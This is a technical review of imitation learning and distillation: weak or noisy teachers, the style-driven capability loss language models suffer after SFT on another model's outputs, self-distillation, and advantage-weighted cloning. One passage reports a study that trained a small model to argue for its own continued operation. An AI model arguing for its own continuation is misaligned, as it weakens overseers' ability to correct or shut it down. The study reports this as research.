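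With the temperature-4 teacher, cloning and both versions of standard distillation left the student at 0%, below where it started. The reverse version of NAIL raised it above 9.09%. The paper is inconsistent about the forward version. In the main text, only the reverse version beats the untrained student, but in the appendix both do. NAIL thus produced a student better than both its noisy teacher and the student before training.

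But the teacher was only superficially bad, because a higher temperature doesn't change which token is most probable. It still had a good underlying policy, as the theory requires. The experiment doesn't show what a student could learn from a teacher that never had the ability to solve the problems.

### Why low temperature doesn't settle the matter

These results are consistent with the earlier finding that a perfect copy of a noisy expert makes no errors when sampled at low temperature. In the addition task, the right total is still the most common next entry after an error-free start, at about 83%. A perfect copy that always wrote its most probable token would therefore get every sum right.

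The results differ because they assume different amounts of data. A perfect copy requires unlimited recordings of every situation, including the last steps of error-free trajectories. In practice, few recordings get that far without an error. Of the three million that Sriraman and colleagues used for cloning, only about 9,000 would have been free of errors to the end. In the corridor with η = 0.02 and 500 rooms, only about four in 100,000 recordings reach the last room, which is too few labels for a reliable vote.

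Sampling at low temperature can therefore remove noise in situations that the data covers well. A chess opening or a walking robot's stride recurs so often that the right action is easily the most common one in the data. Long tasks are a problem when their late steps require something the learner couldn't have learned from earlier steps.

### What the guarantees need from the demonstrator

Both remedies assume that the demonstrator's errors are at least partly random. A systematic error, such as the pilot's late turn, appears in every answer, no matter how often the learner asks.

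The demonstrator must also be available for questions. This rules out archives of old flights or chess games, and a person may find it hard to name the right action while someone else is in control. A teacher model can do so easily, but running it throughout training takes computing time. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) describes an approach that needs less computation because it collects the student's answers and the teacher's feedback once and reuses them. On problems the teacher failed, the method estimates which of the student's attempts still carry useful feedback and gives those more weight. Adding these weights raised scores by up to 2.7 percentage points, which suggests that a teacher's feedback can be useful even on problems it gets wrong.

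The remaining assumption is that the demonstrator's underlying policy is good. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li et al., 2026) shows the target of distillation when a student has several teachers, some of them unhelpful. Training on the teachers' own answers leads, as before, to an ordinary average of their probabilities. On-policy distillation in its reverse form leads to a geometric average, which multiplies the probabilities together, takes a root and rescales the result. As a simplification, the paper counts the student's starting policy as one of the teachers. The table applies this to a student and one outside teacher, weighted equally, and shows the probability of the right answer to a question with two possible answers.

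| Student before training | Teacher | Ordinary average | Geometric average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 50% (guessing) | 74.5% | 91% |
| 90% | 0.01% (confidently wrong) | 45% | 3% |

Both averages make this capable student worse. On-policy distillation does less damage when the teacher has no information about the answer and far more when the teacher gives a wrong answer high probability. Di and colleagues also show that over long answers the geometric average can favour a wrong opening. An opening gains weight if the teachers assign similar probabilities to its continuations, whether or not it is right.

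### When the underlying policy is poor

DAgger and NAIL have no way to improve on a poor underlying policy, because their only information is what the demonstrator would do. Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, add a score for each finished attempt. Their algorithm, LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search), works as follows:

1. The learner performs the task up to some step.
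2. The algorithm tries every possible action at that step.
3. For each action, either the demonstrator or the learner finishes the task, with the choice made at random. The demonstrator finishes with probability β.
4. The algorithm scores the results and trains the learner to prefer the actions that led to the lowest loss.

Who finishes the task matters because the value of an action depends on the actions that follow it. Suppose a driver must choose between two roads. If the demonstrator drives the rest of the way, road A takes 60 minutes and road B takes 61, because the demonstrator never takes the shortcut on road B. A learner that knows the shortcut could take road B and arrive in 20 minutes, but it never finds this out if the demonstrator always finishes the trip. Having the learner always finish removes the demonstrator's help and leaves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which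 is much harder.

The guarantee for the mixture, writing J for expected loss (so lower is better), is

β(J(L) − J(D)) + (1 − β)G ≤ Hδ

where δ is a training error and G measures how much the learner could still gain by changing its choices at a single step. G can't be negative. If δ is small, the learner is either about as good as the demonstrator with little left to gain from such changes, or it is already much better than the demonstrator. This holds however bad the demonstrator is. It doesn't promise the best possible policy, and Chang and colleagues prove that reaching a point where no single change helps can take a number of updates that grows exponentially with H.

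They tested the method on parsing, where a program works out which word each word in a sentence depends on. The table shows the percentage of words the program got right, by the demonstrator's quality and by who finished the attempts.

| Demonstrator | Demonstrator finishes | Mixture | Learner finishes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Suboptimal | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
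| Picks any legal action | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

With the mixture, replacing an optimal demonstrator with one that picked arbitrary actions lowered performance by only 1.1 points. The scores must provide most of this protection, since a learner that finished every attempt itself still reached 87.5%. Computing the scores required the correct parse of every training sentence, which is much richer supervision than a demonstration. *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) adapts LOLS to language models. Instead of choosing randomly between the demonstrator and the learner, it uses the demonstrator to guide training for a set number of rounds, and the learner then continues by reinforcement learning.

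## Why can a strong language model get worse after copying another model?

When a capable model copies a weaker one, it may take on the teacher's lower ability, like the learner in the earlier example that fell from 80% towards its demonstrator's 60%. But language models sometimes also get worse after copying a better model, possibly because they adopt the teacher's way of working. Two models can reach the right answer by different methods, and the student may replace methods it used well with ones it uses badly.

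Either cause would make a student worse after it copies a weaker teacher, so a drop in performance alone doesn't show which cause is responsible. The most useful experiments pair a student with a stronger teacher or with a copy of itself.

### How chat replies can damage mathematics

Off-model SFT is SFT on answers that a different model wrote. In May 2026, researchers measured its side effects on student models from several families. They trained each student on one teacher's replies to prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday chat requests. They mostly used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They then gave each student 200 problems from each of four tests: IFEval (following precise instructions), MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and a set of harder Olympiad problems.

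Most students kept their scores on IFEval and MMLU. Some did much worse on MATH-500 and the Olympiad problems, and the size of the drop varied widely between student-teacher pairs. An MMLU answer takes a single token, while the mathematics problems usually need long reasoning. Within MATH-500, scores also fell more on the harder levels. Alpaca contains a few simple mathematics problems, but removing them made no difference, so the students hadn't just copied bad solutions. With 200 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the smaller drops may be noise.

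The researchers considered four explanations. The simplest is that the student imitates a less able teacher, since even chat replies might contain clues to how capable their writer is. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen models also got worse at mathematics after copying Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which are both stronger. When the researchers fitted a line relating each student's decline to the gap in ability between student and teacher, the line reached zero decline only where the teacher scored about 13 points higher than the student. It therefore predicted a substantial decline from copying a teacher of equal ability.

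That regression is weak evidence. Most of the fit comes from the Llama models, which were poor at mathematics and tended to damage the students that copied them. Without them, the correlation was 0.389, so the gap explained only about 15% of the variation in losses. A teacher's lower ability probably still plays some part, and a later section describes strong models that got worse after SFT on weaker models' answers.

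A second explanation, that the student gets worse because it is trained on text it finds very unexpected, has only weak support. Perplexity, which measures how unexpected a model finds a text on average per token, was only weakly related to the damage. The researchers also trained students on lists of three-digit numbers written by another model, which had higher perplexity than the chat replies but did much less harm.

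A student trained on another model's text can keep its mathematical ability, so the training doesn't act like random noise in the weights, which would make the student worse at everything. The researchers trained students on a mixture of examples. Half were labelled "mode A" and written in the student's own style, and half were labelled "mode B" and written in the teacher's. At test time, the students did worse at mathematics only under the mode B label, even though the weights were the same under both.

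### An unfamiliar way of reasoning

The fourth explanation, which the researchers favour, is that the student adopts a style of reasoning it can't use well. Style here means the habits a model relies on to solve problems: its usual phrases, the order of its steps, the checks it makes and how it lays out the work. Qwen models, for example, normally set out mathematics with headings and formal notation, but stopped doing so after copying Llama-8B.

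The researchers' main evidence is that the damage is easy to reverse. A little more training on chat replies that the student had written before it was trained to copy the teacher usually restored most of its performance. A handful of chat replies can't teach a model Olympiad mathematics, so the ability must still have been there. The researchers also gave damaged Qwen students the opening of an answer that Qwen had written earlier. The students' scores rose much faster than those of Llama models given the same kind of help.

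Two further tests support the same conclusion. Some Qwen3 models can answer either directly or after writing out their reasoning. When they copied only direct answers in training and then used reasoning in the test, they lost less ability. Some students also kept more of their ability when they saw examples of the teacher's replies in the prompt during training but not in the test. This worked fairly well for Qwen-235B and DeepSeek but less well for Llama-70B and Qwen-4B.

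Unusual wording alone does little damage. The researchers had models answer like a pirate, then trained each model on its own pirate answers. This caused little or no loss in performance, except on IFEval, which directly penalises some of the quirks of pirate speech. So if a change in style is what makes a model worse after copying another, it must be a change in the stylistic habits the model uses to reason.

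The recovery doesn't settle which cause was at work, though. A student that had learned to imitate a less able writer might also recover when it went back to its own replies, and every student in the recovery test had copied Llama-8B, a weak teacher. Recovery was also incomplete when the researchers trained all of Llama-70B's weights instead of using LoRA, and that model's scores fell in both modes of the two-mode test. Letting a damaged Qwen model try each Olympiad problem up to 64 times narrowed the gap with the original model but didn't close it. Reinforcement learning didn't consistently restore performance either. The researchers call each piece of evidence for the style explanation weak and their conclusion tentative.

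### The same content from different writers

A cleaner test would keep the content fixed and change only the writer, which is roughly what *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) did. The aim was to teach a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, two new behaviours: showing concern for animals and arguing for its own continued operation. GPT-4.1 wrote the original answers. Then either GPT-4.1 or Qwen rewrote them to bring out the reasons for the behaviour, and Qwen trained on one version or the other.

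The versions in the student's own words hurt its score less on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. They also taught the new behaviours less strongly, so part of the benefit may come from changing the student less. A follow-up with other writers provides stronger evidence. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger teacher, also lowered the GPQA score, while rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model related to the student, preserved it about as well as the student's own. Resemblance to the student seems to have mattered more than the teacher's ability.

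The student's rewrites were still off-policy, because the student would not have produced them from the question alone. The harm in this experiment therefore came from text in another model's style, not from off-policy data in general.

De la Fuente and Conmy then tried a remedy on a larger model, Qwen3-32B. They were training it on Claude Opus's reasoning and answers to respond in the spirit of a philosophy of impermanence, and its GPQA score had dropped. Mixing in Qwen's own answers to ordinary instructions unrelated to the philosophy during training recovered most of the lost score and kept the new behaviour. Adding Qwen's answers only after the main training also restored the score but weakened the behaviour. Claude Sonnet's answers to the same instructions didn't restore the score, so the remedy needed Qwen's own writing and not just more varied training data.

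Training a model on its own writing isn't always safe, however. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model write two sets of 800 correct answers to mathematics problems. The model wrote one set unaided, using about 12,000 tokens per answer. For the other, it was given a correct solution and used only about 2,000. They then trained the model on each set separately.

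Training on the unaided answers only slightly lowered the score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, from 54.8% to 51.0%. Training on the guided answers lowered it to 20.2%, and the score on MATH-500 fell from 92.2% to 65.5%. Every training answer was correct and came from the model itself, so neither a weaker teacher nor wrong answers can explain the drop.

Kim, Luo and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of expressions of doubt. In a sample of 100 problems, the model used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" about 180 times per answer when it worked alone and 9 times when it could see a solution. A model that can see the solution has little reason to hesitate, but a student model that copies its confidence may stop catching its own mistakes. In a separate experiment, they used reinforcement learning with a penalty on ten such words, and the model's scores fell again,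 though by less. Its answers also got shorter, so shorter reasoning may explain some of the drop.

### When a small student copies a strong one

An unfamiliar style can also be worth learning if the student can use it. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten students on solutions to 7,500 competition problems. Some learned from long solutions with branching and backtracking, others from short, direct ones. In a second comparison, the solutions came from a teacher with either 72 billion or 3 billion parameters. The table gives the Qwen2.5 students' average scores on five mathematics tests, omitting one model size.

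| Student size | Long solutions | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

The smallest student models learned more from short solutions and from the small teacher model, while larger students learned more from long solutions and the large teacher. Li, Yue and colleagues call this the small-model learnability gap. Small students that copied long solutions sometimes repeated themselves and failed to stop. The gap was smaller for a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics than for a general model of the same size, which suggests that knowledge of the subject matters as well as size.

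Several of the differences are too small to mean much, since one of AIME's 30 questions moves the five-test average by about 0.7 points. The table also compares trained students only with each other, so we can't tell whether either kind of training beat no training. The 32-billion-parameter student is a partial exception, because the short solutions came from that same model and training on them probably changed it little. Its extra 14 points from long solutions therefore look like a real gain from another model's style.

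Mixing long and short solutions helped small students. With one part long solutions to four parts short ones, the three-billion-parameter student scored 45.9, higher than it did after training on either kind alone. It wrote about 1,250 tokens per answer, compared with 3,385 after training only on long solutions and 576 after training only on short ones.

### Copying an agent's plans

Habits matter even more when a model acts as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a database. The software around the model, called its harness, includes the instructions, the tools and the rules for what the model sees and may do. In *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models*, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to tune a harness to suit a version of Qwen3-Coder on seven business tasks, including payroll audits, stock alerts and website management.

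A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then performed the same tasks. The researchers trained Qwen on the full trajectories of Gemini's successful attempts and some of Qwen's own successes. The table shows the average success rate over the seven tasks.

| | Plain harness | Harness tuned to Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen before training | 29.2% | 78.0% |
| Gemini | 84.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen after copying Gemini | 35.5% | 63.1% |
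| Qwen after correction of single turns | – | 79.7% |

Under the tuned harness, copying a better agent made Qwen worse on all seven tasks. For one payroll audit, the harness included an instruction to check the output once and then save it. Before the training, Qwen finished in 14 to 20 steps. Afterwards, it worked out the right answer but kept checking it, opening the same view 29 times and never submitting the result in 78 steps. When asked how many reviews a website had approved, a Gemma model copied Gemini's brisk style, skipped filtering the list and gave the total for all reviews. The tuned harness had raised Gemma's success rate on website management from 46.7% to 55.6%, but copying Gemini cut it to 41.1%.

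Yu and colleagues conclude that Qwen picked up the expert's knowledge but also a style of planning it couldn't carry out. Under the tuned harness, planning failures rose from 1.1% to 14.6% of all failures, while the share due to missing knowledge fell slightly, from 46.2% to 44.5%. But Qwen failed far more often after the training. If about 22% of attempts failed before and 37% after, then as a share of all attempts, planning failures rose from about 0.2% to 5% and knowledge failures from about 10% to 16%. On these rough figures, planning explains only about a third of the increase in failures.

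It is also unclear how much tuning the harness mattered. Planning failures also rose under the plain harness, from 0.9% to 11.5% of failures, yet Qwen's average improved. The improvement came from three tasks on which Qwen had succeeded less than 17% of the time, while its score barely changed on the three where it started strongest. This fits the earlier contrast between a novice and a capable learner. The tuned harness may have made imitation harmful partly by raising Qwen's starting success rate, which left more room for it to fall.

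The third kind of training kept most of each trajectory in Qwen's own style:

1. Qwen attempts the tasks under the tuned harness.
2. An automated agent finds the turn at which each failed attempt went wrong.
3. An expert model writes three replacements for that turn, and a judge picks the best.
4. Qwen trains on the attempt with only that turn changed, along with some of its own successes.

Like DAgger, described in the previous section, this corrects the student in situations the student itself reaches. Planning failures stayed rare, at 1.8% of failures. The rise in success from 78.0% to 79.7% is small compared with the variation between runs and could be chance, but the difference between 79.7% and the 63.1% from full imitation is far too large to be chance.

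### Why the loss favours unfamiliar tokens

The SFT loss gives another model's habits a lot of influence because it corrects a student most strongly on tokens to which the student assigns low probability, and those are often where the two models' habits differ. Li, Yue and colleagues found that after a student was trained on long solutions or on solutions from a large teacher, the tokens whose ranking changed most were mainly stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let".

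Other losses treat unlikely tokens differently. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, consider any loss f(p) that falls as the probability p of the demonstrated token rises. The size of the push on that token's raw score is

push = −f′(p) × p(1 − p)

where f′ is the slope of the loss. For the usual −log p, the slope is −1/p, so the push is 1 − p. For the simpler loss −p, the slope is −1 and the push is p(1 − p).

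| Probability of the demonstrated token | Push under −log p | Push under −p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

At a probability of 0.01, the usual loss pushes 100 times as hard as −p, while at 0.90 the two push almost equally. Training with −p therefore mostly refines outputs to which the model already gives a reasonable probability, and it barely changes the model's firm habits.

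Which loss works better depends on what the model already knows. Li, Qiu and colleagues measured this knowledge by the average probability the model gave to the training answers before training. The table shows one model for each kind of task. It gives average scores for mathematics and medicine, and exact matches for puzzles made of letter art.

| Task and model | Average probability before training | Score before training | After −log p | After −p |
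| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.2% | 22.7% | 36.5% |
| Medicine, Llama-3.1-8B | about 0.5 | 21.9% | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 0% | 35.2% | 0% |

In mathematics, a version of the usual loss that ignored every token below a probability of 0.2 scored 38.2%, even better than −p. With a smaller mathematics model, training on only the most probable 10% of tokens beat ordinary SFT on all tokens. The unlikely tokens acted mainly as noise for these models. But the models had almost everything to learn on the puzzles, and −p gave the right tokens so little weight that no model solved any.

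These results don't directly test a strong student with a weak teacher, because a high average probability doesn't show that the model is better than the demonstrator. The usual loss also slightly raised the mathematics model's average score, but it lowered the AIME score from 6.0% to 2.7%, while −p raised it to 8.8%. Switching to −p makes a capable model less likely to learn unfamiliar errors, but also less likely to correct its own.

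Perplexity hardly predicts the damage, perhaps because it averages over all tokens, whatever their role. A random three-digit number is very surprising but has no bearing on how to solve an equation. An unexpected "therefore" where the student would have checked its work is less surprising but may matter far more. Nobody in these experiments measured the two kinds of token separately, so this is only a plausible explanation.

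*SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a lower learning rate, which makes each update to the weights smaller, greatly reduces the harm that training on a specialised subject does to general abilities. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal) finds that how much a model forgets depends on how far its behaviour on the new task has moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts tends to keep it close to the original, while SFT can move it far away.

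### Learning from a demonstration in one's own words

Self-distillation fine-tuning tries to teach a model the content of a demonstration without its style. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model in two roles. As the student it sees only the question, and as the teacher it also sees an expert's answer, with an instruction to respond in its own way. Training is then on-policy distillation, as in the previous section: the student writes an answer and the teacher guides each next token. The demonstration sits in the teacher's prompt instead of serving as the text to copy, and the teacher changes slowly, as a running average of the student's weights. In symbols, the basic objective is to minimise

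KL( π(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c) )

where x is the question, c is the demonstration and the teacher's side stays fixed during each update. In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got better results with the two distributions in the opposite order.

The method works only if the demonstration makes the model a better teacher without changing how it responds too much. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model succeeded 42% of the time alone and 100% with the matching demonstration in its prompt. The prompted model also stayed closer to the original than a model trained on the demonstrations by SFT, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

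The clearest comparison with ordinary SFT used Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The medical training data contained answers but no reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy | Average tokens per answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 31.2% | 4,612 |
| After SFT | 23.5% | 3,273 |
| After self-distillation | 43.7% | 4,180 |

SFT shortened the model's reasoning and lowered its accuracy, while self-distillation using the same answers raised its accuracy by 12.5 points. On questions about disasters that happened after the model's original training, a Qwen2.5 model got 89% fully right after self-distillation and 80% after SFT.

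Training a model on answers without reasoning can do harm that its score doesn't show. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, a study of fine-tuning from May 2026, found that such training improved Qwen3-14B's accuracy on chemistry questions, but the model quickly stopped producing valid reasoning, as smaller models also did. This seems to conflict with the earlier result that Qwen3 models lost little by copying direct answers. However, that test switched reasoning back on after training, and training on direct answers may leave the ability to reason intact while making the model less likely to use it.

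Self-distillation requires a model that is good at learning from an example in its prompt. On science questions, the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did worse with self-distillation than with SFT, while the seven-billion model did four points better and the 14-billion model seven points better. Training takes about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. The student sometimes picks up odd phrases from the teacher, such as "Based on the text" when there is no text. The method also worked poorly for turning a model that doesn't reason aloud into one that does, because it keeps the student close to its earlier behavior.

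Having a teacher assess a model's own attempts doesn't always protect the model's reasoning. Kim, Luo and colleagues tested a method in which the teacher sees a full solution while assessing the student's attempts. On varied mathematics problems, this lowered their reasoning model's AIME score by about 40%, because the teacher's confident style led the student to express doubt less often. Removing the reasoning from the solution reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. The method had improved results in chemistry, where the questions came in only six main types and the model could safely learn shorter routines.

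Shenfeld and colleagues used expert demonstrations and left flawed ones to future work. A strong model that sees a bad answer in its prompt may recognise the mistake or copy it. Self-distillation reduces the harm from an unfamiliar style, but no one has tested whether it also reduces the harm from a weak demonstrator.

### How weak teachers can flatter later training

A weak teacher can also make later training look more effective than it is. In 2024, many open language models were trained first with SFT on a teacher model's answers, then on preferences from a critic model that compared pairs of answers. The second stage often brought large gains. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues noticed that the teacher was usually GPT-3.5 and the critic was the stronger GPT-4, so the second stage might only be making up for the weak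 first one.

One study trained several models on the same prompts in different ways. After SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, feedback from GPT-4 raised most models' win rate against an older model by more than 10 percentage points. But plain SFT on GPT-4's answers matched or beat both stages combined. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. Results with Claude in both roles were similar. Plain SFT did this well even though the model that supplied the feedback also judged the final test, which should have favoured feedback training.

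Sharma and colleagues illustrate the reason with a simulated choice among 100 answers ranked by quality. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Copying the teacher brings the student close to the 80th percentile. Feedback on the student's own answers improves it less, because the student almost never produces a very good answer for the critic to prefer. The researchers expect that feedback could improve the student more than copying would if the student's attempts already included answers above the teacher's level.

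## Can weighting demonstrations by quality fix the problem?

Cloning gives a demonstrator's best and worst actions the same weight. If the recordings also contain rewards, a learner can copy the good actions more than the bad ones, and it often outperforms the demonstrator as a result. But the gain depends on accurate estimates of quality, and a learner that started well above the demonstrator can still get worse.

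### An error that more data can't remove

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, bound how far a cloned policy falls short of the best possible one. If no trajectory can earn more than 1 in total, the shortfall is at most about

(C* − 1)H / 2 + |S|H / N

leaving out logarithmic factors. N is the number of recorded steps and |S| the number of possible situations. H is the effective length of the task. It equals 1/(1 − γ), where each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before, so γ = 0.95 gives H = 20.

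C* measures how well the data cover what the best policy does. Each action in each situation makes up some share of the best policy's steps and some share of the recorded steps. C* is the largest ratio of the first share to the second. It equals 1 if the best policy produced the data, and it grows when the demonstrators neglected something the best policy does.

The second term shrinks as the data grow, but the first stays the same however many recordings there are. With C* = 1.02 and H = 20, the first term is 0.02 × 20 / 2 = 0.2, a fifth of the maximum return. That is a lot for a small flaw in the data. At C* = 1.02, everything the best policy does appears in the data at least 98% as often as under the best policy. The bound is a worst case, so a particular learner may lose less. C* also exceeds 1, through no fault of the demonstrator, if a robot starts from different positions in use than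 it did in the recordings.

Offline reinforcement learning also trains on fixed recordings, but it uses the rewards in them. Kumar and colleagues analyse a version designed to underestimate the value of rarely recorded actions. Their bound on its shortfall has no fixed term, so the shortfall goes to zero with enough data, even when C* is above 1. But they prove that when C* is exactly 1, no method improves on cloning in the worst case, because all the remaining error comes from situations missing from the data.

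### Keeping only the best recordings

Filtered cloning, the simplest way to use rewards, ranks the trajectories by return and clones only a top fraction. For a language model's own answers, a program that checks the final result can act as the filter. Filtering can lower C*, but it also leaves less data. Suppose keeping the top tenth lowers C* from 1.02 to 1.005. At H = 20, the fixed term falls from 0.2 to 0.05, while the term that depends on the amount of data becomes ten times as large. Filtering therefore helps when data is plentiful and uneven in quality.

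Filtering whole trajectories by outcome keeps the blunders in a won game and discards the good moves in a lost one. *BAIL* (2019) filters single actions instead. It estimates an upper envelope of the returns in the data, roughly the best result seen from each kind of situation, and clones the actions whose returns came closest to it.

### Weighting each action by its advantage

A softer approach keeps every recorded action but copies some more than others. The usual weights come from a short calculation. Fix one situation, and let μ(a) be the probability that the demonstrator takes action a. Let A(a) be the advantage of that action over the demonstrator's average. The aim is to find the policy π that maximises

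Σ π(a) A(a) − λ KL(π ‖ μ)

The first part favours good actions. The second penalises moving away from the demonstrator, because the data say little about actions unlike those in the recordings. The number λ sets the price of moving away. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, add a multiplier ν for that condition and set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero:

A(a) − λ [log(π(a)/μ(a)) + 1] − ν = 0

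Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = μ(a) exp(A(a)/λ) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, reach the same formula by maximising the advantage under a fixed limit on the divergence.

To train a learner towards this policy, minimise the KL divergence between the two, with the target policy first. The recorded actions already occur at the rates μ(a), so the result is the cloning loss with a weight on each step:

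loss = − Σ exp(A(sₜ, aₜ)/λ) log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The method doesn't require knowing the demonstrator's probabilities, so it can be used on old logs of human play. When λ is very large, all the weights are close to 1 and the method becomes ordinary cloning. When λ is small, almost all the weight goes to the best recorded action.

Suppose a demonstrator chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the actions are worth 0, 0.5 and 1. The demonstrator earns 0.25 on average, so the advantages are −0.25, +0.25 and +0.75. The last column of the table shows what happens if the only error in the value estimates is a value of 1.1 for the worthless action.

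| λ | Worst action | Middle action | Best action | Expected value | Expected value with the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infinite (cloning) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 44% | 36% | 20% | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 7% | 27% | 66% | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | under 1% | 2% | 98% | 0.99 | 0.06 |

At λ = 0.25 the learner earns more than three times as much as its demonstrator. But a learner that already took the best action 87.5% of the time and the middle one 10% would have an expected value of 0.925. Complete training at λ = 0.25 would lower that to 0.79, because the formula uses the demonstrator's probabilities, not the learner's. At λ = 0.1 the same learner would improve to 0.99 if the value estimates were right, but fall to 0.06 if they contained the error. Sharper weights let a capable learner gain from weak demonstrations but make it depend more on the value estimates.

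### Five ways to estimate an advantage

Five well-known algorithms use weights of this kind and differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage. *Exponentially Weighted Imitation Learning for Batched Historical Data* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) introduced the earliest, MARWIL (monotonic advantage re-weighted imitation learning). MARWIL takes the return that followed an action, subtracts a neural network's prediction of the average return from that situation, and rescales the result so that the same λ suits different tasks.

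AWR (advantage-weighted regression), from Peng and colleagues, replaces the observed return with a blend of observed rewards and predictions, which varies less from one trajectory to the next. It also caps the weights, since an exponential can make a single step dominate the training. Subtracting the average return multiplies every weight within a situation by the same factor, so the relative weights of the actions there stay the same. But it keeps situations in which every action leads to a high return from dominating the training, and performance dropped noticeably when Peng and colleagues left out the subtraction.

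In CRR (critic regularized regression), a neural network called a critic predicts the return of any given action. A recorded action's advantage is the critic's prediction for it minus the average prediction for actions drawn from the learner's current policy. In *Critic Regularized Regression*, Wang, Novikov and colleagues (2020) tested two versions, one that weights recorded actions by the exponential of their advantage and one that keeps only those with a positive advantage. They describe AWAC (advantage-weighted actor-critic) as equivalent to the exponential version.

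The fifth, implicit Q-learning (IQL), comes from *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021). It also uses a critic, but it compares the recorded action with a baseline closer to the best recorded action than to the average one.

| Algorithm | Value of the recorded action | What it is compared with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MARWIL | Return that followed it | Predicted average return from that situation |
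| AWR | Blend of observed rewards and predictions | Predicted average return from that situation |
| CRR and AWAC | Critic's prediction | Critic's average for the learner's current actions |
| IQL | Critic's prediction | A high value among the recorded actions |

Wang, Xiong and colleagues prove that, if the advantages are correct, the reweighted policy is at least as good as the demonstrator in every situation, because the weights shift probability towards actions that beat the demonstrator's average. This guarantee doesn't rule out making a learner worse if it was already better than the demonstrator.

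One test of MARWIL, which weights demonstrations by quality, used data from a car-racing simulator. Half of the 20 recorded runs followed a rule that drove well, and the other half used random actions. Plain cloning scored 2,710, while MARWIL scored 5,583 with mild weighting and 9,492 with the strongest weighting tested. The researchers also trained a model on millions of human replays of the mobile game *King of Glory*, and it reached the level of an experienced player in one-against-one matches.

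The gains don't appear everywhere. *BAIL* reports that MARWIL performed about as well as cloning on MuJoCo, a set of simulated walking and running tasks. On similar tasks, Peng and colleagues found that AWR matched or exceeded the demonstrators when it learned from a fixed set of a million recorded steps.

How strict the weights should be depends on the task. The table shows some of the scores Wang, Novikov and colleagues report. Their stricter filter keeps an action only if the critic scores it higher than the best of several actions drawn from the learner's policy.

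| Task | Cloning | Exponential weights | Filter | Stricter filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple walker, walking | 417 | 901 | 936 | 951 |
| Cheetah, running | 407 | 577 | 453 | 415 |
| Humanoid, running | 382 | 586 | 412 | 226 |
| Humanoid, running down a corridor | 220 | 918 | 484 | 245 |

On the easy walking task, the strictest rule did best. On the humanoid running task, the filter kept only 10% to 12% of the recorded actions, and the stricter filter kept 2% to 5%. The researchers suspect that this left too little to learn from, and the stricter filter scored below plain cloning. All three versions of CRR also used the critic during the test to choose among several actions that the policy proposed, which accounts for part of the improvement over cloning.

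### Lucky outcomes

Returns can mislead when the environment is partly random. Wang, Novikov and colleagues give an example with two levers. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing, while the other always gives 0.9. Two thirds of the recorded pulls are of the risky lever, so the average recorded reward is 0.63.

Filtered cloning does badly here. The third of the recordings with the highest returns are all lucky pulls of the risky lever. A learner that copies them will always pull that lever and earn 0.5, less than the demonstrators.

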